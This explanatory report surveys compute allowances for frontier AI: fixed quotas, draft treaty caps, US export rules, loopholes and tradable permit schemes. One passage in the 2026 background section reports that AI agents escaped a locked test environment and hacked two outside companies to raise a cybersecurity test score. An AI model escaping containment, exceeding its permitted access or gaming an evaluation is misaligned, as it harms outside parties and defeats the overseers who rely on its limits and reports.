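# Compute allowances for frontier AI: fixed quotas and adjustable ones

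## What a compute allowance is

A compute allowance is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that an AI company or a country may use for a stated purpose in a stated period. The purpose is usually to develop the most capable models, called frontier models. Supporters want such limits because more computing power has so far tended to produce more capable AI, and because many of them fear that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to test and control them.

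The main design dispute is whether the limit should change in response to evidence. A fixed quota keeps the size, or schedule of sizes, that its drafters set at the start. An adjustable allowance rises or falls with something measured later, such as a score on a test of dangerous skills.

### Compute, its units and its uses

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and the word is used for two quantities. One is an amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The other is a speed, counted in operations per second (FLOP/s). Chips are rated by speed, while a training run, the process that builds a model, is measured by the amount of calculation it uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example that connects the two. Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so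 one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the size of a training run.

Real runs are far larger than that. Meta says that training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as nearly 4,000 A100s would perform in a year at full speed. The first version of Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, had by xAI's own account about 100,000 of Nvidia's faster H100 chips. Their combined rating is roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed the site could repeat Meta's run in under five days, but chips in a real run reach perhaps 40% of their rating, so eleven days is a better estimate. Both examples are two years old, and the industry has built bigger since.

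Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance. An A100 is rated at a bit under a third of an H100's performance, so 100,000 A100s come to about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

A developer uses its compute mainly for serving customers, safety research and capability research, which is all the work that makes models more capable, including training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an imagined developer that puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 19% into serving customers and 4% into research that does not advance capabilities. Another 4% runs the classifiers that screen for misuse, and 7% sits idle. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any company's books.

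The distinction between these uses is different from the technical distinction between training a model and running it, which engineers call inference. A chatbot uses inference to answer a customer's request for a recipe. A developer who runs a thousand copies of the same model to write code for its successor is also using inference, but this is capability research, and a limit on training alone would not cover it.

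### Why regulators look at compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is by far the easiest of the technical inputs to govern. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost while the owner keeps the original.

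They attribute the advantage to four properties:

- Detectability. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power, which is hard to hide.
- Excludability. A government or supplier can keep chips out of someone's hands. Keeping an algorithm out of someone's hands after it has leaked is close to hopeless.
- Quantifiability. People can measure, report and verify an amount of compute. There is no comparable unit for the quality of an idea.
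- A concentrated supply chain. A small number of firms dominate key steps in making AI chips, among them chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator therefore has few suppliers to deal with.

An allowance depends on all four properties. Detectability lets an authority notice when a developer exceeds its limit, and quantifiability lets it set the limit in the first place. Excludability lets it penalize violations by cutting off access to chips or cloud services, and concentration means there are only a few suppliers to control. The description of the supply chain is from early 2024, and concentration is the property most likely to change, because a country that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues list evasion and "decoupling" among the risks of governing compute.

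Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. An outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can also check the compute figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

All of this makes compute convenient to limit, but compute is only a proxy for harm, which is what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy because some models that took a lot of compute may be of little concern, and some small ones could be dangerous. The relationship between compute and harm also changes over time because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, keeps improving. A fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP therefore permits a more capable model each year. Much of the case for adjustable allowances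 starts from this change.

### Allowances and their neighbours

As defined above, a compute allowance specifies a party, an amount, a purpose and a period. For example, "Company X may use no more than 10^26 FLOP on capability research in 2027" specifies all four. Several better-known policies look similar but omit at least one of these elements or use the number for something other than setting an allowance.

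A reporting threshold is also an amount of compute, but developers may legally exceed it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, attaches duties such as testing and incident reporting to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but sets no ceiling. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. Choosing the right number matters more for an allowance, because setting it too low prevents some harmless models from being built instead of just subjecting them to extra paperwork.

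A tax on compute sets a price and lets each developer decide how much to buy, so the regulator learns the quantity only later. With an allowance, the regulator knows the quantity in advance but not the cost. An export licence governs who may receive chips, and usually where. It can restrict a country's supply of compute, but it does not normally limit how many operations the chips may perform, or for what purpose, once they have arrived.

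A pause is the policy most similar to a compute allowance, since it amounts to an allowance of zero for one use of compute. A developer that pauses the training of new frontier models can keep serving customers with its existing ones, so a pause doesn't necessarily require switching off any chips.

### Four design choices

Anyone drafting an allowance has to settle four things, and a decision on one mostly leaves the others open.

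The most technical question is what to count. The simplest rule limits the compute used in a single training run, but a developer can weaken it by doing more work outside the run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on narrower data, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually using about 1% as much compute as the main run. The estimates are from 2024 or earlier, and anyone writing a rule now would want new measurements, but they show that a per-run limit might miss much of what improves a model.

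A limit on chips held, measured in H100-equivalents, is easier to inspect because chips stay in one place, but it doesn't distinguish chips used to serve customers from chips used to train a successor model. A limit on yearly use still applies when a developer splits one large run into ten small ones, but it requires continuous metering.

The remaining option is a share of the firm's own compute. Larsen and Dean propose limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, with the rest going to other uses such as customers and safety research. A share spares the regulator from choosing an absolute number and lets the business grow, but the allowance grows too. Moving from the 64% in their imagined disclosure to 15% cuts capability research by a factor of a little over four. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind training runs has grown about fourfold a year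 since 2010. If a firm's total compute grew that fast, its 15% would match the old 64% in absolute terms after about a year. It could take longer, since total stocks may well grow more slowly than the largest runs, but a constant percentage is still a loose limit for a fast-growing firm.

An allowance can be given to each developer or to a country as a whole. Suppose a government gives each of five developers 200 units of compute. If five more companies enter the field and receive the same allowance, the national total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units without anyone breaking a rule. A national allowance of 1,000 units would keep the total fixed, but the government would then have to divide it among ten developers. Rival governments negotiating limits would probably care about the national total, because it determines how far each side can advance in AI.

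An allowance may let its holder sell unused compute. Its size may be set in advance or change with new evidence. A limit that shrinks by 10% every January is still a fixed quota if the original text set that schedule, because nothing learned in the meantime affects it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sorts proposals for slowing AI in a similar way, by whether they are conditional, what safeguards they require, which research inputs they restrict and what someone would have to verify.

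Trading and adjustability are independent, though people easily confuse them because both make a rule more flexible. Two small cases illustrate their independence. In both, developers A and B start the year with 100 units each.

In one case, the law fixes the total at 200 units of compute and lets two developers, A and B, trade their allowances of 100 each. A buys 40 units from B for a promising project, leaving A with 140 and B with 60. In June, tests show that the newest models are much better at breaking into computer networks than expected. The total stays at 200 because the law doesn't tie it to test results.

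In the other case, the law forbids trading, so A cannot buy any of B's allowance, but it cuts both allowances to 50 if a model passes a set score on the network test. When the June result arrives, the total drops from 200 to 100.

Trading moves compute between developers, while adjustment changes the total amount available. A law could allow one, both or neither. A regulator who worries that the limit wastes money on the wrong projects should consider trading, but trading won't help if the limit is the wrong size.

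### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, these were questions for specialists. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for the means to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued outright for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing the July attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Altman and Elon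 Musk joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic and OpenAI each published further proposals on 30 November, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises.

The employees' letter is short and more modest than its reputation. Its signatories say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not call for a pause or use the word "compute". One copy has 1,171 signatures; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 by 29 July.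 Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter's signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes personal comments from some of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he does not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want there to be a way to slow AI development, but weak evidence that they want a compute allowance.

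The link between pacing and compute came from people who tried to specify how AI development could be slowed. About a week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a first set of domestic proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. They took pacing to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed within a jurisdiction. Amodei's essay is vaguer about how pacing would be carried out, though Holland & Knight report that the coordination he suggests among companies in democratic countries could extend to limits on training compute. ChinaTalk's later *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that a limit on inputs such as compute is the most representative version of pacing proposed.

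A brief search of the news up to December 2026 found no compute allowance in force in any country, and no bill that plainly sets one. The nearest formal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not list a compute quota among the main provisions. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic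 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). That improves the prospects for some kind of AI legislation, though the White House may still resist it.

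## Fixed quotas on training runs and chips

No country had a compute allowance in force by December 2026, so fixed quotas exist mainly as drafts, three of which are detailed enough to compare. All three were written out of fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work, but the amounts of training they would allow differ by a factor of a thousand. The closest equivalents in law are two American export rules, one of which the government never enforced.

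### Three draft caps

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. States that joined would forbid anyone, including their own armed forces, to develop, deploy or possess an AI system above it. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits. The ceiling applies to each system separately, so a state could build any number of systems just below it. Miotti and Wasil admit in the treaty text that compute is an imperfect stand-in for a system's capabilities.

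The same figure appears in a much longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an agreement that regulates training runs by size. A run of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. Above that, a developer must show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before the run starts, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

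Post-training, which is any further training of a finished model, is capped lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could stop people from greatly improving them.

A limit on chips supports the limits on training. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic pace, would reach the lowest training threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

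Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP for two reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high could be fatal, so they want it well below the level they consider dangerous. They also want a margin in case training methods improve. The limit is lower than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and they point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

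A quota also has to define which operations it counts, because chips can do arithmetic on longer or shorter numbers, and an operation on 8-bit numbers is less work than one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink its total by switching to a shorter format. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, so their 10^24 operations are a somewhat different amount of work.

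Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would allow far more compute. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model. It also proposes limiting the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP/s, about the combined rating of the 100,000 H100s in the first version of xAI's Colossus. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 38 times the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues but less than 4% of Aguirre's.

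The difference comes largely from what each cap is for. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence well before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he leaves most of the risk from lesser systems to liability law and licensing.

All three drafts are partly adjustable, because each lets somebody revise the numbers, and Miotti and Wasil's treaty schedules a review every year. But no test result or formula changes the caps automatically. People have to agree to change them, and rival governments may never agree.

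### The nearest legal precedents

The AI diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to a quota on AI computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners. For many of the remaining countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), officials would presume approval until the country reached a cap, which the White House described as the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced chips per country. Officials would presume denial for more sensitive destinations.

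A separate allowance let each small buyer receive chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, and an H100 scores 15,824. Companies with a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

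The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that training produces) of an unpublished model if its training had taken 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Developers could still train models of any size.

Most of the compliance duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. The country caps are therefore a precedent for writing a quota into law, but they don't show how one would work. Nobody found out, for example, whether importers would have split their orders among many small buyers to stay within the exemption.

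For years American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers, apparently within the law. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies from China and certain other countries.

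National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s. Linked data centres that share workloads count together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by renting a little from each of several sites. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a provider uses the chips to train a model for one of these companies, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

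The limit is fixed, but it is a quota only to the extent that BIS refuses licences above it. ChinaTalk reports that BIS will decide each application individually and has not stated what factors it will consider. The limit also allows large training runs, since 758 H100s at 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

Still, the rule could have a large effect. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls the supply figures illustrative, and the largest unknown in its estimate is how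 many chips the rule will reach.

One reason for doubt is legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. Other reasons are practical. Chinese firms may rent through intermediaries, and the administration may not enforce the rule vigorously.

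### The case for a number that stays put

A fixed quota lets companies plan their data centres, which take years to finance and build. A developer that might lose half its allowance after a bad test result would struggle to decide how many chips to order. Suppose instead the law forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP until 2030. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about a month, so a company would have little reason to build a much bigger cluster for training, though it might still want more chips to serve customers.

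A fixed quota is also relatively easy to check. An inspector has to establish how much compute a developer used, which is difficult enough between rivals, but doesn't have to establish how dangerous the resulting model is. Scher and colleagues observe that arms treaties often use numerical caps because numbers prevent arguments about what a vaguer phrase means. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The limit was clear, although the two countries could still dispute whether a particular explosion had exceeded it.

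In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre similarly argues that a worldwide rule has to be a hard limit and as unambiguous as possible, and that a handful of large companies in the chip supply chain could do most of the verification.

Fixed quotas also give developers less to lobby over. If an allowance depends on a safety score, developers have a reason to lobby at every review over who designs the test, who runs it and how the result is interpreted. With a fixed quota, most of the argument happens in the original negotiation, although companies can still argue about definitions and exemptions afterward.

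The rental rule, for example, exempts chips that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A generous reading of this exemption could therefore free a large part of the compute that the rule is supposed to restrict, without any change to the limit of 12 million units.

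### What the same cap permits later

The main weakness of a fixed cap is that algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP permits whatever *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP could have produced at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the cap would have to fall to *C* / *g*^*t*.

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year, a rate they take from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^26 FLOP could achieve what would have required 27 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability constant, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency rises 6-fold a year, the gain over three years is 216-fold, and the cap would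 have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose today.

These rates are quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so a 6-fold gain is only a little outside it.

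| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10^26 FLOP is worth after three years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Cap that would hold capability constant after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10^28 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The interval probably understates the uncertainty for a regulator. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. A regulator wants to know about skills such as breaking into computer networks, in models that developers now build partly by other methods. Those skills may not improve at the same rate as text prediction did.

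Drafters could schedule the cap to fall to a third of its previous level every January, but this works only if they are right that efficiency will triple each year. If efficiency instead rises 6-fold a year, the cap will be eight times too high after three years. If it rises 1.8-fold a year, the cap will be between four and five times too low by then, and will block models no more capable than those it allowed at the start.

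Progress is also uneven, and the people who set a schedule can't anticipate inventions that cause large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Limits on chips have the same problem. If efficiency rises 3-fold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that monitoring home computers would be practical, and they think it would be wrong. Cheaper hardware makes this harder, since more people could afford a cluster of any given speed.

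Their solution is to restrict research as well. The agreement would ban work on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they don't believe that limits on compute would hold for long without it. Anyone who rejects a research ban therefore cannot adopt the compute limits alone and expect a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to remain effective.

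### Other ways past a fixed limit

Developers now also improve models after the main training run through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A cap on the main run alone doesn't limit this later training. Scher and colleagues explicitly count reinforcement learning as training, and they intend their ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training to limit it.

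The limit may still be too high. The powerful enhancements that Heim and Koessler describe usually use about 1% as much compute as the model's original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^23 FLOP, just within the limit. The limit alone would not stop such a run, though inspectors could refuse it or insist on approved methods.

A model can also get better answers by working longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, and spending more compute on that reasoning tends to improve its answers to difficult problems. This compute is used for inference, so a limit on training doesn't restrict it. Scher and colleagues mention the approach as an early sign that AI progress may come to rely less on large training runs. They think their proposed agreement would probably suffice if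 governments adopted it soon, but might not if they delayed.

They also say that controls would have to cover inference once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could substantially automate AI research. Such a model looked more remote when they wrote in 2025 than by September 2026, when Amodei cited the growing use of AI to build its successors as a reason to slow down in his essay.

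Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference. He intends it to cover a whole system of connected models and software, because a limit on each copy would do little if a developer could run a thousand copies together. But it is hard to decide where one system ends. Ten groups of models that exchange a few pages of text each day might count as one system or ten, and their permitted combined speed would be ten times higher if they counted as ten.

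Another way around a cap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with far less compute than it would otherwise need. A cap that counts only the small model's own training ignores the compute used to train the larger one. This matters most if powerful models already exist when the cap begins, since developers could go on distilling them for years. A drafter could add the larger model's compute to the small model's total, but if thousands of models were distilled from a published one, this would make nearly all of them illegal. Inspectors who see the training data could instead refuse runs that rely on another model's answers, but they would then have to judge the data's contents, which a fixed cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

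Finally, a developer forbidden to do a run of 10^25 FLOP could train its model in stages and present each stage as a separate run, unless the law adds them up. Scher and colleagues apply their post-training ceiling to each run separately, so ten further runs of 10^23 FLOP would together equal the whole amount allowed for an original model. An explicit limit on cumulative compute would close this gap.

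Splitting by location is harder to prevent. Someone could place 15 H100s in each of a hundred buildings and try to train one model on them over the internet. The agreement treats chips as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together on the same task, and it limits their combined memory to make this less practical. The rule is fairly clear, but enforcing it depends on finding the sites.

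### Compute as a proxy for risk

A more basic objection, which would remain even if all these gaps were closed, is that compute is too poor a guide to danger to determine which models may be built. Heim and Koessler are reluctant to use compute alone even to decide which safeguards a model needs, whereas a cap uses it to decide whether a model may exist. A cap would require an exemption for a very large model that only steers cars, but could allow a small model that specialises in designing viruses without any review.

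Aguirre accepts much of this. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and describes a cap as a "somewhat blunt tool", but he defends it as a backstop. Under his plan, courts and regulators would make ordinary decisions about risk by looking at how capable, autonomous and general a system is. The cap would limit the damage if they got one of those decisions wrong. It doesn't have to rank models by danger to do this, as long as the most dangerous ones need a great deal of compute.

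Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly. They propose limiting compute instead because a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, which is too late if it is already beyond control.

The backstop argument works better for a high cap than for a low one. At 10^27 FLOP a cap interferes with few projects, so it does little harm if compute turns out to be a bad guide. At 10^24 it would be the main rule for the whole industry, since it would forbid new models trained with as much compute as dozens already in use, most of them apparently without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues defend this restriction as a precaution, which is reasonable if there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, the figure they use. A reader who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will probably find the restriction much too severe.

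A high cap has the opposite weakness of permitting too much. Aguirre concedes that a limit on compute is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, and his own would become less restrictive each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of 10^27 FLOP could achieve after three years what required 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. He expects that the limit may have to come down and calls it "adjustable as appropriate", which leaves open what evidence would justify a change and how large it should be.

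## Tradable compute permits

Even a cap set at the right level can cost more than necessary, because some developers could give up compute far more cheaply than others. Cap-and-trade addresses this by having the regulator issue permits for a fixed total and letting developers buy and sell them. American regulators have used it for air pollution since the 1990s, and the European Union has used it for carbon dioxide since 2005. Trading leaves the total unchanged, so it doesn't address rising algorithmic efficiency.

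### How cap-and-trade works

Suppose that, without a limit, two developers, Alder and Birch, would each use 140 units of compute a year. The government caps their combined use at 200 units a year and gives each developer 100 permits, each allowing one unit. Anyone who uses a unit without a permit pays a fine much larger than the unit is worth.

Each developer now has to give up 40 units. It drops its least valuable projects first, so each further unit costs more to give up than the last. Suppose Alder's projects are more profitable, so that after giving up *n* units, giving up another costs it about $3*n* million in lost profit, compared with about $*n* million for Birch. At 40 units, one more permit is therefore worth about $120 million to Alder, while Birch would lose only about $40 million by selling one. Both gain from a sale at any price in between.

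As Birch sells permits, its remaining projects are the more valuable ones, so it asks a higher price for each further permit. As Alder buys, its remaining uses for permits are less valuable, so it offers less for the next one. The two prices meet at $60 million, after Birch has sold 20 permits. Above that price, Birch would offer more permits than Alder wants, and below it, fewer.

| | Alder uses | Birch uses | Alder's lost profit | Birch's lost profit | Total lost profit |
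|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 100 | 100 | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| With trade | 120 | 80 | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

These losses exclude the $1.2 billion Alder pays Birch for the 20 permits. After that payment, Alder is $600 million and Birch $200 million better off than they would be without trade.

No other way of dividing the 200 units costs less than $2.4 billion. Whenever one more permit is worth more to one developer than to the other, moving it to that developer saves the difference, until the two values are equal. The regulator doesn't have to know either developer's costs to get this result. The initial allocation affects only who ends up with the money, as long as neither developer can manipulate the price. If the government had given Alder all 200 permits, Alder would still have used 120 and sold the other 80 to Birch.

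"Least cost" here means the least profit lost by the developers. The calculation leaves out what they do with the compute.

### Permits for high-stakes training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes cap-and-trade for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their compute and by signs of what the models can do, then cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Christoph adds a risk multiplier to the carbon model. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute.

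Christoph proposes no particular weights, so the figures in this example are invented. One permit covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1 and trades at $2 million. A developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100 permits at that multiplier. Evaluators find that outsiders could easily steal the finished model, so they set the multiplier at 1.5, and the developer needs 150 permits, which cost $300 million. If the developer fixes its security and tests the model more thoroughly, the multiplier drops to 0.8, and the same run needs 80 permits, which cost $160 million. The developer therefore saves money if the improvements cost less than $140 million.

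The multiplier also makes the cap a limit on estimated risk instead of compute. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits and the average multiplier is 1.5, developers can use a total of about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the average falls to 0.8, the same permits allow 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly twice as much. This makes the scheme partly adjustable, since evaluators' findings can raise or lower the compute total without anyone amending the law.

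Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors catch one illegal run in ten, and the permits for a run cost $200 million, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Such fines may be enough for carbon, where a polluter who gets away with an extra tonne does little harm and can make up for it later, but a developer can't make up for an illegal training run if the resulting model escapes or enables an attack.

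### Permits for serving customers

The most mathematical of the proposals, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), aims instead to cut AI's use of electricity and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference for customers, because they think a blanket cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental" to research.

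The government would give each company free allowances according to the formula *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*:

- *A* is the company's allowance, in units of electric power.
- *O* is its output, meaning the number of operations it uses.
- *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, the same for every company.
- *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1. The government could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the rules last year or abused a monopoly.

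If a company actually uses power *E* per operation, its allowance covers *F* = *A*/*E* operations. Suppose it has been using 100 units of compute, its *C* is 1, and it needs 20% less power per operation than the benchmark. Its allowance then covers 125 units, and it can sell the surplus. A company at the benchmark can keep using 100 units.

The formula sets no fixed ceiling on compute. If a company's output doubles and the government updates *O*, its allowance doubles. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and say this would reduce the total number of operations. But if *B* and *E* fall at the same rate, *F* stays the same and electricity use falls instead.

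They also prove that companies use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company's error rate falls as 1/*x*^*k* when it uses *x* operations, and each operation costs *a*. The company's best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). When it can buy or sell permits at a price *b* per operation, each operation also uses up a permit the company could have sold, so the best choice falls to *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). If *k* is 1 and the permit price equals the running cost, compute use falls by about 29%. The company's allowance *F* doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that the first allocation didn't affect how much Alder and Birch used.

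The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Bornstein and Bedi take the permit price as given and positive. In a real market, the price would fall to zero if the government issued more permits than companies wanted. In their model, a plain tax of *b* per operation would have the same effect on use. The model covers only one year, so it leaves out how this year's use affects next year's allowance. If *O* were a simple two-year average, an extra operation today would add half an operation to the allowance in each of the next two years. For a company at the benchmark, the extra permits would return nearly everything it had paid, so it would have little reason to use less compute.

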